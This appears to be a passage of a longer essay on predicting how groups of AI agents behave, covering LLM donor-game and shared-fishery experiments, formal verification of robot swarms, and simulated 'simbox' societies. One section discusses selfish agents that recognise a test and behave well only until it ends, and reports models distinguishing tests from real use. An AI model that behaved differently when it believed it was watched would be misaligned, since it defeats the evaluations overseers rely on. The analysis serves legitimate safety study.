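Because no pair meets twice, a generous agent can benefit only through its reputation. Suppose a donor gives up c, the recipient gains b, and the donor knows the recipient's record with probability q. In the classic theory, a group that gives only to agents with good records can resist free riders if q × b > c. Here b is twice c, so donors would need to know the record more than half the time.

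Under this rule, agents that give to everybody do just as well as agents that refuse free riders, and if the unconditional givers become common, free riding becomes advantageous again. A more stable norm lets a donor keep its good reputation when it refuses someone with a bad one. To apply that norm, an agent has to know how its partner's earlier partners behaved. Vallinder and Hughes therefore showed donors what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

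Only agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more generous on average. With GPT-4o, average resources declined in all five runs, although the absolute changes were tiny. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then crashed. The strategies changed too. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open by giving 20 percent of its units, and one in the tenth generation planned to open with 6 percent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one first-generation agent planned to open with 40 percent and one in the tenth generation with 62 percent, though the later agent planned to give less to anyone who had recently given less than 24 percent.

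When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to a single step, generosity grew less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no longer grew with Gemini 1.5 Flash. This fits the theory that donors need to know how a partner's partners behaved, but donors also learn less from a shorter record about how generous the group is.

#### The spread between runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced cooperative groups in only three of five runs, though Vallinder and Hughes write that it does so "reliably". The first generation gave away an average of 50, 53 and 54 percent in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. They suspect that a group cannot recover if its initial generosity is below some threshold.

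Five runs are too few to establish a link between initial generosity and the outcome. Even if there were no link, there would be a one in ten chance that the two runs that failed were also the two that started least generously. But the variation in outcomes is important. The agents in all five runs had the same model, instructions and rules, so a designer who ran the simulation once could have seen either a generous society or a selfish one.

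#### Selection on individual results

The agents with the most units of their own survive in this experiment, so the selection resembles the kind that failed with hens. It favours generosity only if the other agents reward it. In the best run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best run with GPT-4o. The Claude agents seem to have been better at withholding gifts from agents that gave little, though Vallinder and Hughes call this effect quite weak.

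Selection may not explain the whole trend. New agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while those using GPT-4o were often less generous. Part of the change may therefore have come from the way each model rewrites advice, and it could continue whether or not generosity benefited the agents. The donor game had no comparison group without selection to separate these two causes. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), which studies selection among agents in a market, includes such a group.

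Vallinder and Hughes also let donors punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet punished in 0.06 percent of encounters and ended up with more resources on average than without the option. Agents using Gemini 1.5 Flash punished in 14 percent of encounters and ended up with much less. A designer who added punishment to support cooperation would have helped the Claude agents but harmed the Gemini agents.

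### Fishing in a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a test in which agents share a resource, much like the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, but can also talk. Five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately decide how much to catch, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months.

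If the lake holds h tons and the group catches x, the stock recovers fully when 2 × (h − x) is at least h, so the group can take up to half. From a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 15 instead, only 25 tons remain, which grow to 50. If the group tries to catch 75 tons again the next month, it empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues ran each of sixteen models five times, and the fish in the lake lasted the full year in only 16 of the 80 runs they list. Eleven models never sustained the lake. The table shows how many times out of five each of the other five models did. It also covers two versions with the same arithmetic but a different story, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factory owners polluting a river.

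| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record in the fishery, but its sheep pasture lasted only two months. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only one quantity, while the pasture involves two, sheep and grass. GPT-4-turbo's success in the fishery was a poor guide to how it would handle the same problem in another setting.

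Survival is also an incomplete measure. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both kept the lake alive for the full year, but GPT-4o's agents caught an average of 71 tons each and GPT-4-turbo's caught 109, out of a possible 120. Some groups were too cautious. After one group caught a total of 49 tons, just within the limit, an agent proposed a joint limit of 40.

#### The effect of talk

To measure what conversation contributed, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had done best overall. Overuse, the share of individual catches above the sustainable limit, rose by about 22 percentage points on average across the three stories. These are the results for the fishery:

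| Model | Months survived, with talk | Months survived, without talk | Overuse, with talk | Overuse, without talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9.6 | 10.5 | 18.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 | 10.2 | 28.5% | 25.7% |

Piatti and colleagues describe communication as critical to cooperation. Their results support this for restraint, but much less for survival. In the fishery, no model's groups survived longer on average when they could talk, and Qwen-110B's groups lasted longer in silence. Across all three stories, talk added about a month of survival, which was not statistically significant. The effect was larger in some cases, such as the pollution story, where GPT-4o's groups lasted 9.2 months with talk and 2.4 without it.

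#### "What if everyone did this?"

People often judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it, which philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues tried to prompt this reasoning by adding one sentence to each agent's memory, giving the current sustainable limit and warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more.

On average, groups then survived four months longer, and each agent collected 29 more units. In the fishery, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude 3 Haiku went from no successful runs to five out of five. With the sentence, Llama-3-70B's groups also succeeded in every pollution run, but they still destroyed the pasture in the first month.

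The sentence raised a moral question and also supplied the answer to a calculation. When tested alone on the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku calculated the sustainable limit correctly at most 9 percent of the time, so the number may have been what its groups needed. Llama-3-70B's improvement is harder to explain that way. It calculated the limit correctly every time when told to assume equal catches, but chose a sustainable catch in only 4 percent of solo tests. Apparently it could calculate the limit but did not apply it until the sentence made it relevant. Piatti and colleagues did not test the number and the warning separately, so their experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

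*Kant-Q* (2026) applies the same idea to the fishery without a language model or any hint. Its agents learn by trial and error, but the learning method chooses one action for all of them, so they can only learn what happens when everyone does the same thing. Each agent then catches the full 120 tons. This is good evidence that universalization can solve the problem when all agents follow it.

#### A greedy newcomer

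Piatti and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent does not cooperate. They let four agents using GPT-4o fish together for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to make money and not care whether any fish remained. The lake still lasted the full year in every run, though the catches became less equal. In one run, the newcomer took a large share at first, then less after the others talked to it. In the stories about a pasture and a river, every group collapsed. Across all three stories, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 percent.

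### Are the agents repeating textbook experiments?

The text used to train language models probably includes papers about these games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that agents in the naming game may simply be doing what they know people do in such games. They gave 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were worse at predicting the final agreement, but many still did.

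Barrie and Törnberg doubt that researchers can hide the game by replacing the letters with unusual symbols, because the structure would still be recognisable. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to invent one from which they could also learn something interesting about human behaviour. Barrie and Törnberg also object to the program's rule for updating an agent's list of names. The rule keeps only the last name that matched, which makes further matches on that name more likely and, in their view, makes agreement trivial.

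Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), the team behind the naming game, answer the second objection in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that the rule is a standard part of the game, and that agreement within pairs does not guarantee agreement across a group. If every pair kept the first name it matched on, different pairs would end up stuck on different names.

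The main objection is that the models were recalling research on the naming game. To test this, the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. Every model answered "one opponent" all five times. A model recalling that research should have expected a population, since most of the studies involve populations. The researchers also argue that a memorised script cannot explain why a committed minority succeeds, because an agent that knew the textbook advice would keep using the established name.

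The strongest evidence in Flint Ashery and colleagues' reply is the collective bias. A model may have learned from textbooks that groups agree, but textbooks give no reason to favour M over Q, and different models favour different names. The reply is less convincing about agreement itself. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might infer from prior knowledge that it should repeat a success, which they regard as a natural response to the instructions. They also admit that it is hard to test conclusively whether a model that recognises a game is using prior knowledge of that game.

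The objection is more serious for the other two experiments, because cooperation is a well-known answer to both dilemmas. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that one model's training data may have included more about a particular game than another's. Flint Ashery and colleagues report a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse. In informal trials, most models gave published research as the basis for their choices.

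A sociologist using language models as stand-ins for people may have to discard a result of this kind. A designer cares less about why the agents cooperate than about whether they will still cooperate after release. Agents that recognise a textbook fishery might behave just as well in a real one, but fail in a less familiar situation with the same structure. GPT-4-turbo's results with fish and sheep show that changing the story can be enough to cause such a failure.

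### Results with newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in the donor game and in GovSim, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents would do today. The collective bias is the finding best supported across models. It appeared in the four original models, and Flint and colleagues found it again in GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, although its strength and direction varied.

There are signs of progress in the fishery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) presents a method in which agents first work out whether their roles overlap and whether they are competing for the same thing. In its GovSim example, all five agents take exactly 10 tons in the first month, although none of them had proposed that amount. One month of one example is not enough to calculate a survival rate. One agent also justifies its catch with the textbook formula for a population with limited room to grow, the kind of prior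 knowledge that concerns Barrie and Törnberg. GovSim has been public since 2024, so later models may also have learned about the test itself.

Better reasoning does not necessarily make agents more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which agents contributed to a common fund and could join an institution that punished those who did not. Models built for reasoning avoided the cost of punishing others and free-rode on others' contributions more often, which lowered earnings for individuals and the group. A designer should therefore repeat the group test whenever the underlying model changes.

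Agents in the original donor game could not exchange opinions about their partners, but real agents often will be able to. Vallinder and Hughes suggested letting agents gossip about one another, and *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies when public gossip can support giving among self-interested agents.

### What tests of single agents would have missed

Testers usually check a model for bias by asking it the same question many times. In the naming game, 10,000 such questions showed no preference between Q and M, so this test would have missed the bias. But simulations by Flint and colleagues show that a tester can find the bias using a single agent, by recording its response to every possible memory and then working out what a group of such agents would do.

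Testing an agent with every possible memory is practical when there are two words and 1,365 possible memories. With the ten letters of the original game, the same agent could have about 10 billion memories, and for agents that hold a conversation the number has no practical limit. In those cases, testers can sample only some of the situations an agent might face, and they need to run a group to learn which ones are likely.

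In the donor game, a test of opening gifts would have shown that agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to be more generous than those using GPT-4o. It would hardly have distinguished a group that started by giving 47 percent from one that started by giving 50, although one became selfish and the other cooperative. It would also have missed how advice changed from generation to generation.

GovSim provides the strongest evidence for testing agents alone. Piatti and colleagues asked each model, without any contact with a group, how much it would catch. The share of sustainable answers accounted for 92 percent of the variation between models in how long their groups survived. Such a test can identify weak models without a group simulation, but the figure is high largely because many models did badly both alone and in groups.

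The solo test was less informative about the best models. In the fishery version, GPT-4o chose a sustainable catch only 53 percent of the time, yet its groups kept the fish stock from collapsing in every run. The test alone would have made GPT-4o look too unreliable to manage a fishery. It also could not have shown whether GPT-4o's groups could cope with a greedy newcomer, because it involved only one agent.

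## Robot swarms: proving what a group will do

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in the fishery, but five good runs do not guarantee that a sixth would be good. If a group follows simple enough rules, computer scientists can instead prove what will happen in every possible run. They have tried this with robot swarms, which are groups of simple, usually identical robots that react only to what is near them. A swarm's designer writes the rule for one robot and wants to know what the whole group will do. This is the simplest case of predicting a society from its members' motives.

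The main method is model checking. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states, with rules for which state can follow which, and writes the desired property as a logical formula. A program then explores every reachable state and either confirms that the property holds in every possible run or produces a run in which it fails.

### The alpha algorithm

Dixon, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied model checking to the alpha algorithm, a rule for keeping a swarm together that other researchers had already tried on real robots. Each robot has a short-range radio and counts the robots within range:

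- Normally, the robot moves forward.
- If the count falls below a threshold α, the robot turns around to find the others.
- When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing into a clump.

Dixon and colleagues made the model finite by putting the robots on a square grid with edges that wrap around, so a robot leaving at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot faces north, south, east or west and is in one of two modes, moving normally or trying to rejoin the others. Its radio reaches the eight squares around it, and α is 1, so each robot needs contact with at least one other.

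They checked whether every robot is in contact infinitely often, which means that a robot may lose contact but must always regain it. In symbols, this property is G F connectedᵢ for each robot i, where G means "at every moment" and F means "at that moment or later".

### Two robots and three

Dixon and colleagues checked two robots on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, and three robots on grids of 5 × 5 and 6 × 6. They tried four assumptions about timing:

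| Timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |
| Robots take turns in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Robots move in any order, but none stops forever | Fails | Fails |

In one failing run with three robots, two head north, one behind the other, while the third starts beside the rear one and heads south. After one step, the third robot is out of range, so it turns around. But all three move at the same speed, so it stays two squares behind. The leading robots are still in range of each other, so neither turns back. After five more steps, the robots have gone around the 5 × 5 grid and returned to the same positions, and the cycle can repeat forever.

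Neither a longer radio range nor raising α to 2 helped. With α = 2, all three robots could end up travelling in the same direction, each looking for a second neighbour. Dixon and colleagues reproduced these failures in a separate simulation. They also proved that if all robots move at once, a failing run that is possible on an endless grid is also possible on every larger wrapping grid, so they did not have to check larger ones.

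Julien Nembrini had already described this failure in his 2005 thesis. A swarm can lose a robot or a group of robots connected to the rest by a single link, and he designed a second rule, the beta algorithm, to prevent this. Model checking found the flaw without anyone having to think of the right starting positions, but it showed only that the failure can happen, not how often. A designer who would tolerate one lost robot in a thousand runs would need a probabilistic version of the method.

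Whether the proof for two robots holds depends on how the model times their moves, and two teams disagree about that choice. Dixon and colleagues had expected free timing to be the most realistic, since real robots share no clock. After seeing the failures, they decided that it was realistic for all robots to move at once, because real robots move at similar speeds and check for contact several times per step. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, ruled out simultaneous movement because it lets two robots swap squares, which real robots cannot do.

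The property is also too weak for larger swarms. Dixon and colleagues point out that four robots could split into two pairs that never meet again and still satisfy it, because every robot would be in contact with another. A designer who wants one united swarm would need a stricter formula.

### How joint states multiply

On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of 4 ways and be in either of 2 modes, so it has 25 × 4 × 2 = 200 possible states. Each robot's state can vary independently of the others, so r robots have up to 200ʳ joint states. That is 40,000 for two robots, 8 million for three and about 10²³ for ten. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need around three million years to check ten robots, and simulations of the alpha algorithm typically use 40 robots.

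The number of possible states grows rapidly as robots are added, which engineers call the state explosion problem. Dixon and colleagues' program took less than a second to check two robots moving at once, but up to an hour for three on the smallest grid and longer on the next-smallest.

Treating equivalent situations as the same saves work. For example, nothing important changes if the whole swarm shifts one square north. Antuña and colleagues fixed the position and direction of one robot and described the others relative to it. On a 5 × 5 grid, this can divide the number of states by 25 × 4 = 100. It cut one check of three robots from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes and raised the largest grid they could check from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. The alpha algorithm still failed. Each additional robot still multiplies the number of states by 200, so this approach helps more with large grids than with large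 swarms.

Counting interchangeable robots saves much more when each robot has few states. Suppose that 100 foraging robots can each be resting, searching, carrying food or returning empty-handed. They have 4¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 10⁶⁰. But if the robots are identical, it may be enough to know how many are doing each of these things. The number of ways to divide N robots among s states is

(N + s − 1)! / [N! × (s − 1)!]

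If we count only how many robots are in each state, 100 robots and four states give (103 × 102 × 101) / 6 = 176,851 combinations, few enough for an ordinary computer to check. Dixon and colleagues mention an earlier study of foraging robots that used this method and left out the robots' locations.

Leaving out locations was important. With the alpha algorithm's 200 states, ten robots still have about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ possible counts. Counts also don't identify individual robots. If one robot is counted as lost at every moment, the rule that no robot may lose contact for good is broken if it is always the same robot, but not if different robots are lost in turn.

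### Swarms of any size

A swarm's designer may not know how many robots will be working at any time, since some will break down and others may join. Checking swarms of 10, 11 and 12 robots would not show whether a property holds for 13. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) presents a method that can sometimes prove a property for every swarm size at once.

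They model the robot in question individually and replace the others with a record of which states are occupied, but not how many robots are in each. With four states, there are only 15 possible records, whether there are ten other robots or ten thousand. When a robot leaves a state, the model allows for that state being either empty or still occupied.

If a property holds in this simplified model, it holds for every swarm with more robots than the model tracks individually. If the property fails, the result is inconclusive, because the model allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce. For example, robots could keep leaving the same state forever without emptying it.

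In that case, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff, a group size at which every check gives the same result as it would for any larger group. Their program compares the simplified model with real swarms of increasing size. Once a real swarm can do everything the simplified model can, in a sense they define precisely, adding robots will not change the result, so the engineer only has to check sizes up to that point. But some swarms have no cutoff, and the search may never end.

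For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the search took about nine minutes and found a cutoff of three robots. The property failed for three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm. The failing run suggests why, since any number of extra robots could travel with the leading pair and leave the last robot behind.

This proof covers any number of robots, but only in one arena of 25 squares. The robots all start in the same square and have no way to avoid collisions, so the result for a thousand robots applies to robots that can pass through one another.

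### A threshold for each property

Some properties appear only when a group is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a group size above which a given property always holds. A designer could use such a guarantee for the naming game, where Flint and colleagues found that groups of four and groups of six using the same model favoured different words.

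The procedure has three steps:

1. Build a simplified model that records which states are occupied.
2. List its possible histories, cutting each one short once it has repeated a cycle often enough that further repetitions could not affect the property.
3. Work out how many robots a real swarm needs to act out every history on the list.

The property holds for either all swarms of at least that size or none of them, so checking one swarm of that size is enough. This procedure always ends for the kind of swarm the paper defines, whereas the search for a cutoff may not.

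Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a simplified beta algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid as their example, and the property to be checked is that all the robots eventually form one permanently connected group. They calculate a threshold of 16 robots, write that a model checker "would return false" for that size, and conclude that no larger swarm has the property either. They had not yet implemented the procedure. In their work on the alpha algorithm, their model checker ran out of time at seven robots, so the single check at the threshold size could be the hardest part.

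The example is also poor evidence against the beta algorithm. As they describe the rule, a robot turns back when fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect a robot it has lost. They set β to 0, so these robots would never turn back, because the number of neighbours can't be less than 0.

*Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, extends this kind of proof to agents that influence one another's opinions until they agree. Reaching agreement is closer to forming a society than staying together is, but the agents still follow a fixed rule that the designer wrote.

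### Why no method works for every swarm

Model checking always gives an answer for a fixed number of robots with finitely many states, if it has enough time and memory. But the problem of checking swarms of every size is undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case. Kouvaros and Lomuscio credit this result to Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen, who published it in 1986.

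The usual explanation relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A row of identical robots can act as a computer if each robot stores one symbol of memory and passes control to the robot beside it. A row of n robots can then run any program that needs at most n symbols of memory. A program that stops uses only a finite amount of memory, so a long enough row can run it to the end. A method that could always determine whether a program stops on a row of any length would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

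Kouvaros and Lomuscio avoid this difficulty by limiting what the robots can do. In their threshold procedure, the robots move on a finite grid and react to what their neighbours do, but not to how many neighbours do it. Adding robots therefore does not give the swarm unlimited extra memory. Proofs are possible for many particular kinds of swarm, so undecidability gives only limited support to the claim that running a system is the only way to predict it.

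### Agents that learn or converse

All these proofs assume that the robots follow fixed rules, that each has few states, and that the model describes them accurately. None of these assumptions is safe for the agents in the earlier experiments.

Learning changes an agent's rule, so a proof about the agents may no longer apply after they learn something. An engineer could treat everything an agent might learn as part of its state, but there would then be too many states to check. An agent with just 100 adjustable numbers, each with ten possible values, would have 10¹⁰⁰ states.

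Conversation has a similar effect even if the agent's rule never changes. A robot on the 5 × 5 grid has 200 states, while an agent in the ten-letter naming game can have about 10 billion different memories. Two such agents have about 10²⁰ joint states, even though they exchange only single letters.

The model is also harder to get right. An engineer can read an alpha robot's rule from its program, but for a language model, Flint and colleagues had to measure the agent's response to every possible memory. Their equation for very large groups is the counting method with shares instead of whole numbers. It can predict the group well, but only if the agents all get the same instructions and keep the same short memory.

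### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers have begun to apply model checking to groups of agents controlled by neural networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) covers several agents with memory in an environment whose next state is partly unpredictable. The networks are already trained, so their rules are fixed.

An agent's memory in this setting is a list of real numbers, so even a small group has infinitely many states, and a program cannot check them one by one. Hosseini and colleagues describe the networks and the environment with linear inequalities and switches between them. To check whether something will hold for the next ten steps, they can write out all ten and solve the inequalities together. They show that such time-limited questions are always decidable, but that questions about all future time are not, even for a fixed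 number of agents.

They can still answer some questions about all future time in three ways. The simplest is to write out a limited number of steps, which is enough if those steps settle the question, for example by showing that a forbidden state can occur. Another is to look for a run that returns to an earlier state and so repeats forever, as the three alpha robots did. The third is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Piatti and colleagues' fishery is a simple example. If each of the five agents takes at most a tenth of the stock each month, the remaining fish always replace the catch, so the stock can never fall. The difficult part of the proof is showing that a neural network will never take more than a tenth.

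Hosseini and colleagues tested their method on standard learning environments with one agent and with several. For time-limited questions, it was up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of five to seven simulated drones that had learned to find targets and send one another messages. They trained a decision tree, a long series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate each drone's neural network, then ran a probabilistic model checker on the trees rather than the networks. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9 percent of the time, so in a flight of 200 steps a tree would disagree with its network about four times.

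The trees satisfied 16 of the 18 properties, including all five about safety. One of these was that the chance of any collision should stay below 1 percent. Farooq and Iqbal could check all the drones together only in a team of three. For larger teams, they checked each pair and added up the results, using the fact that

P(any collision) ≤ the sum of P(i and j collide) over all pairs i, j

The sum is a valid upper limit if the figure for each pair is right, but the number of pairs grows quickly:

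| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, checking all three together |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, in simulation |
| 10 | 45 | about 1.35% (projected) | none |

With ten drones, the sum would exceed the 1 percent limit even if the team were actually safe.

The figures for each pair are also not fully proved. A drone's behaviour depends on its other neighbours, and Farooq and Iqbal estimated how those neighbours move from 1,000 simulated flights. They put the possible error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs. They say this still leaves the total well below 1 percent, but 0.41 + 1.68 = 2.09 percent, more than twice that limit. They also used simulation to check that results for the trees carry over to the original networks. The close match for seven drones is therefore good test evidence, but not proof, that the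 team rarely collides in conditions like those they simulated.

The drones choose each message from a list of 128 codes. When Farooq and Iqbal tried networks that exchange continuous signals instead, the decision trees imitated them about 12 to 14 percentage points less accurately. Agents that exchange whole sentences have far more than 128 possible messages, and this experiment gives no evidence that a decision tree could imitate them closely enough for a useful proof.

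## Simulated societies as a test, and what they cost

Agents that learn or converse have too many possible states for developers to prove what society they will form, but developers could run a group of them in a simulation and observe them. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI modelled on the brain, argues for this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox is a sealed simulated world in which artificial agents develop together. LOVE stands for learning other agents' values or empowerment, where empowerment is an agent's ability to shape its own future.

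### Raising agents in a sealed world

Cannell and Byrnes agree that an AI could be powerful without altruism, and that designers should build altruism in. In comments to Byrnes, Cannell argues that curiosity or a drive for empowerment is enough to make an agent capable, but that such an agent would be completely unsafe. He thinks altruism needs some innate circuitry and also depends on what the agent learns about other minds. He expects this combination to be more fragile than general learning ability, and perhaps difficult to scale up correctly. Designers who accept this have a strong reason to test grown agents for altruism rather than trust that the code will produce it.

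The test would go roughly as follows:

1. Developers write several designs that differ in how they produce altruism.
2. They raise agents of each design in a world like a detailed video game, with simple technology and no information about computers or the developers.
3. They observe how the agents treat one another, including when an agent has power over others and could gain by harming them.
4. They drop the designs that produce selfish agents, vary the ones that produce altruists, and start again.

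Muir chose his hens in much the same way, by results. Cannell's developers could also look inside an agent's mind, as well as at its conduct. The seal makes the risk of trial and error tolerable, because an agent that turns out to be a tyrant can take over only a simulated village.

If a design passes the test, developers would release new agents built to that design, with different experiences from the agents tested. Developers would therefore still have to infer from the new agents' drives what motives they would learn, though with many grown agents as evidence.

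### Whether the agents would care about people

Byrnes's main objection is that AIs may feel compassion only for one another. He holds that the brain's innate detectors for other people work from rough, overlapping cues. A reward function tuned in a simulation would presumably also use rough cues that fit the simulated companions. An agent with that reward function might then treat real people as members of its group, as outsiders, or as things to which its social drives do not apply. Byrnes thinks nobody can predict which. He points out that people sometimes respond to animals with their social instincts, while those who run factory farms do not.

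Cannell finds such a failure hard to imagine. The agent would need an oddly specific detector that told simulated humans from real ones. It would also have to be confident that the world outside was not another simulated test. People readily see minds in animals and even inanimate objects, so he thinks an agent that grew up among realistic simulated humans would recognise real ones.

His reply is persuasive about recognition, at least if the simulated companions look and act like people. It is weaker about concern, because a factory farmer may know that a pig has feelings and still not sympathise with it. Doubt about whether the outside world is real could also make a selfish agent behave well, but only from fear of getting caught, and only while the doubt lasted.

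Developers could test the agents' concern for people more directly by letting people control some of the characters. The agents would then have to deal with human behaviour, but the simulation would need to slow down to human speed while people were playing.

### Whether the agents would notice the test

A selfish agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until the test ends. Suppose 10 of 1,000 designs produce altruists and another 10 produce selfish agents that recognise the test. If both kinds always pass and all the others fail, half of the designs that pass produce selfish agents, however many times the same test is repeated.

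Cannell's answer is to control what the agents know. An agent that has only ever lived in one world has nothing to compare it with, so crude graphics or odd physics would seem normal. If nobody in that world has heard of a computer, the agent is unlikely to think of a simulation. Developers who monitor its thoughts could also see any suspicion forming.

Today's language models do not meet this condition. They learn from human writing, which includes descriptions of AI tests. Research in 2025 found that leading models could often distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. Developers reported in 2025 and 2026 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. Recognising a test need not change what a model does, but in some experiments models behaved worse when researchers suppressed this recognition.

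Cannell's precaution could work for agents that learn everything inside the simbox, but it widens the gap between test and deployment. An agent that has never heard of computers is of little use to a software company, so the released version would have to learn about the modern world, its own origin, and the tests run on earlier agents. Developers would have observed the design only in agents that knew none of this.

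### The cost of a hundred simulated years

Byrnes has roughly estimated how fast a brain-like AI could run. Computer chips operate about 10 million times faster than neurons. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, a simulated brain would still run 1,000 times faster than a real one. Twenty years of experience would take about a week. Byrnes stresses that the true figure could be much lower or even higher.

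Simulating a society of 1,000 agents for 100 years, or about 5,200 weeks, would take about 5.2 weeks at 1,000 times real time. With one machine per agent, the run would use about 5,200 machine-weeks.

One run would tell the designers little, as Vallinder and Hughes's five runs with the same model showed. Suppose the designers want to try four drives, each at a low, medium and high strength. That gives 3⁴ = 81 settings. If they run each setting 20 times with different random seeds, they need 1,620 societies:

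| Experiment | Societies | Machine-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 5,200 |
| One setting, 20 replicates | 20 | 104,000 |
| Four drives, 81 settings | 1,620 | 8.4 million |
| Five drives, 243 settings | 4,860 | 25 million |

To finish the 81 settings within a year, the designers would need about 162,000 machines, plus more to run the simulated world. Each additional drive triples the number of machines needed, much as each additional robot multiplied the joint states of a swarm.

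Even 20 replicates can miss a substantial failure rate. A society that goes wrong 14 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 runs without a failure (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), and with 81 settings, a few could easily do so by luck.

The total depends on Byrnes's guess. With a speed-up of 10,000 it falls to 840,000 machine-weeks, and with a speed-up of 100 it rises to 84 million. Designers could also save much machine time by abandoning bad settings early. They would have to be careful about judging a setting good, though, because the orchard of Perolat and colleagues looked healthy for hundreds of games before it collapsed.

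#### Time with people

Faster chips cannot speed up a conversation with a person. Byrnes considers a training procedure that requires thousands of hours of live interaction with people. If each agent needs 2,000 hours, its training would take 12 weeks of nonstop conversation, more than twice as long as it takes to simulate the agent's hundred years. The 1.62 million agents in the 1,620 societies would need 3.24 billion hours in total, or a year's full-time work for about 1.6 million people.

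Byrnes suggests that ten copies of an AI could talk to ten people at once and then merge what they had learned. This would shorten the wait, but people would still spend the same total number of hours talking. He prefers videos of people as training material, which would avoid the delay because an AI can watch them at high speed. He warns that teams that insisted on live interaction would fall behind teams that had persuaded themselves it was unnecessary.

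Designers would still need live people to test Approval Reward and to find out how the agents treat humans, so the most important evidence for safety would take the longest to collect.

#### The agents' own welfare

Running the experiment could also be morally wrong. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be conscious, even if its designers try to prevent it. If he is right, the designers would create 1.62 million conscious beings, many of them in societies with deliberately weak sympathy, to see which societies turned out badly.

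### Simulations that researchers have run

Nobody has built a simbox of brain-like agents. The closest existing experiments use language models to simulate the inhabitants of a town or city, or the users of a social network.

Park, O'Brien and colleagues started this line of work with *Generative Agents* (2023), in which 25 agents lived in a small virtual town for two simulated days. Each agent kept a written memory, drew conclusions from it and planned its day. When the researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents told one another about it and several others came. The simulation took several days to run and cost thousands of dollars.

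*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes three later and much larger simulations. Project Sid (2024) put up to 1,000 agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up trades such as farming, mining and guarding, and followed collective rules, including rules on taxes. AgentSociety (2025) has more than 10,000 agents that travel, work and shop in a model of a city. OASIS, a simulated social network, can hold up to a million agents.

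Less thinking goes on in such a society than the number of agents suggests. In OASIS, many actions involve no call to a language model, and only some of the agents are active at any time. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports a run of 19,235 agents over 15 steps that needed about 275,000 model calls. That is slightly less than one call per agent per step, so each agent made at most about 15 decisions. The orchard agents of Perolat and colleagues made far more decisions in a single game, although there were only a dozen agents.

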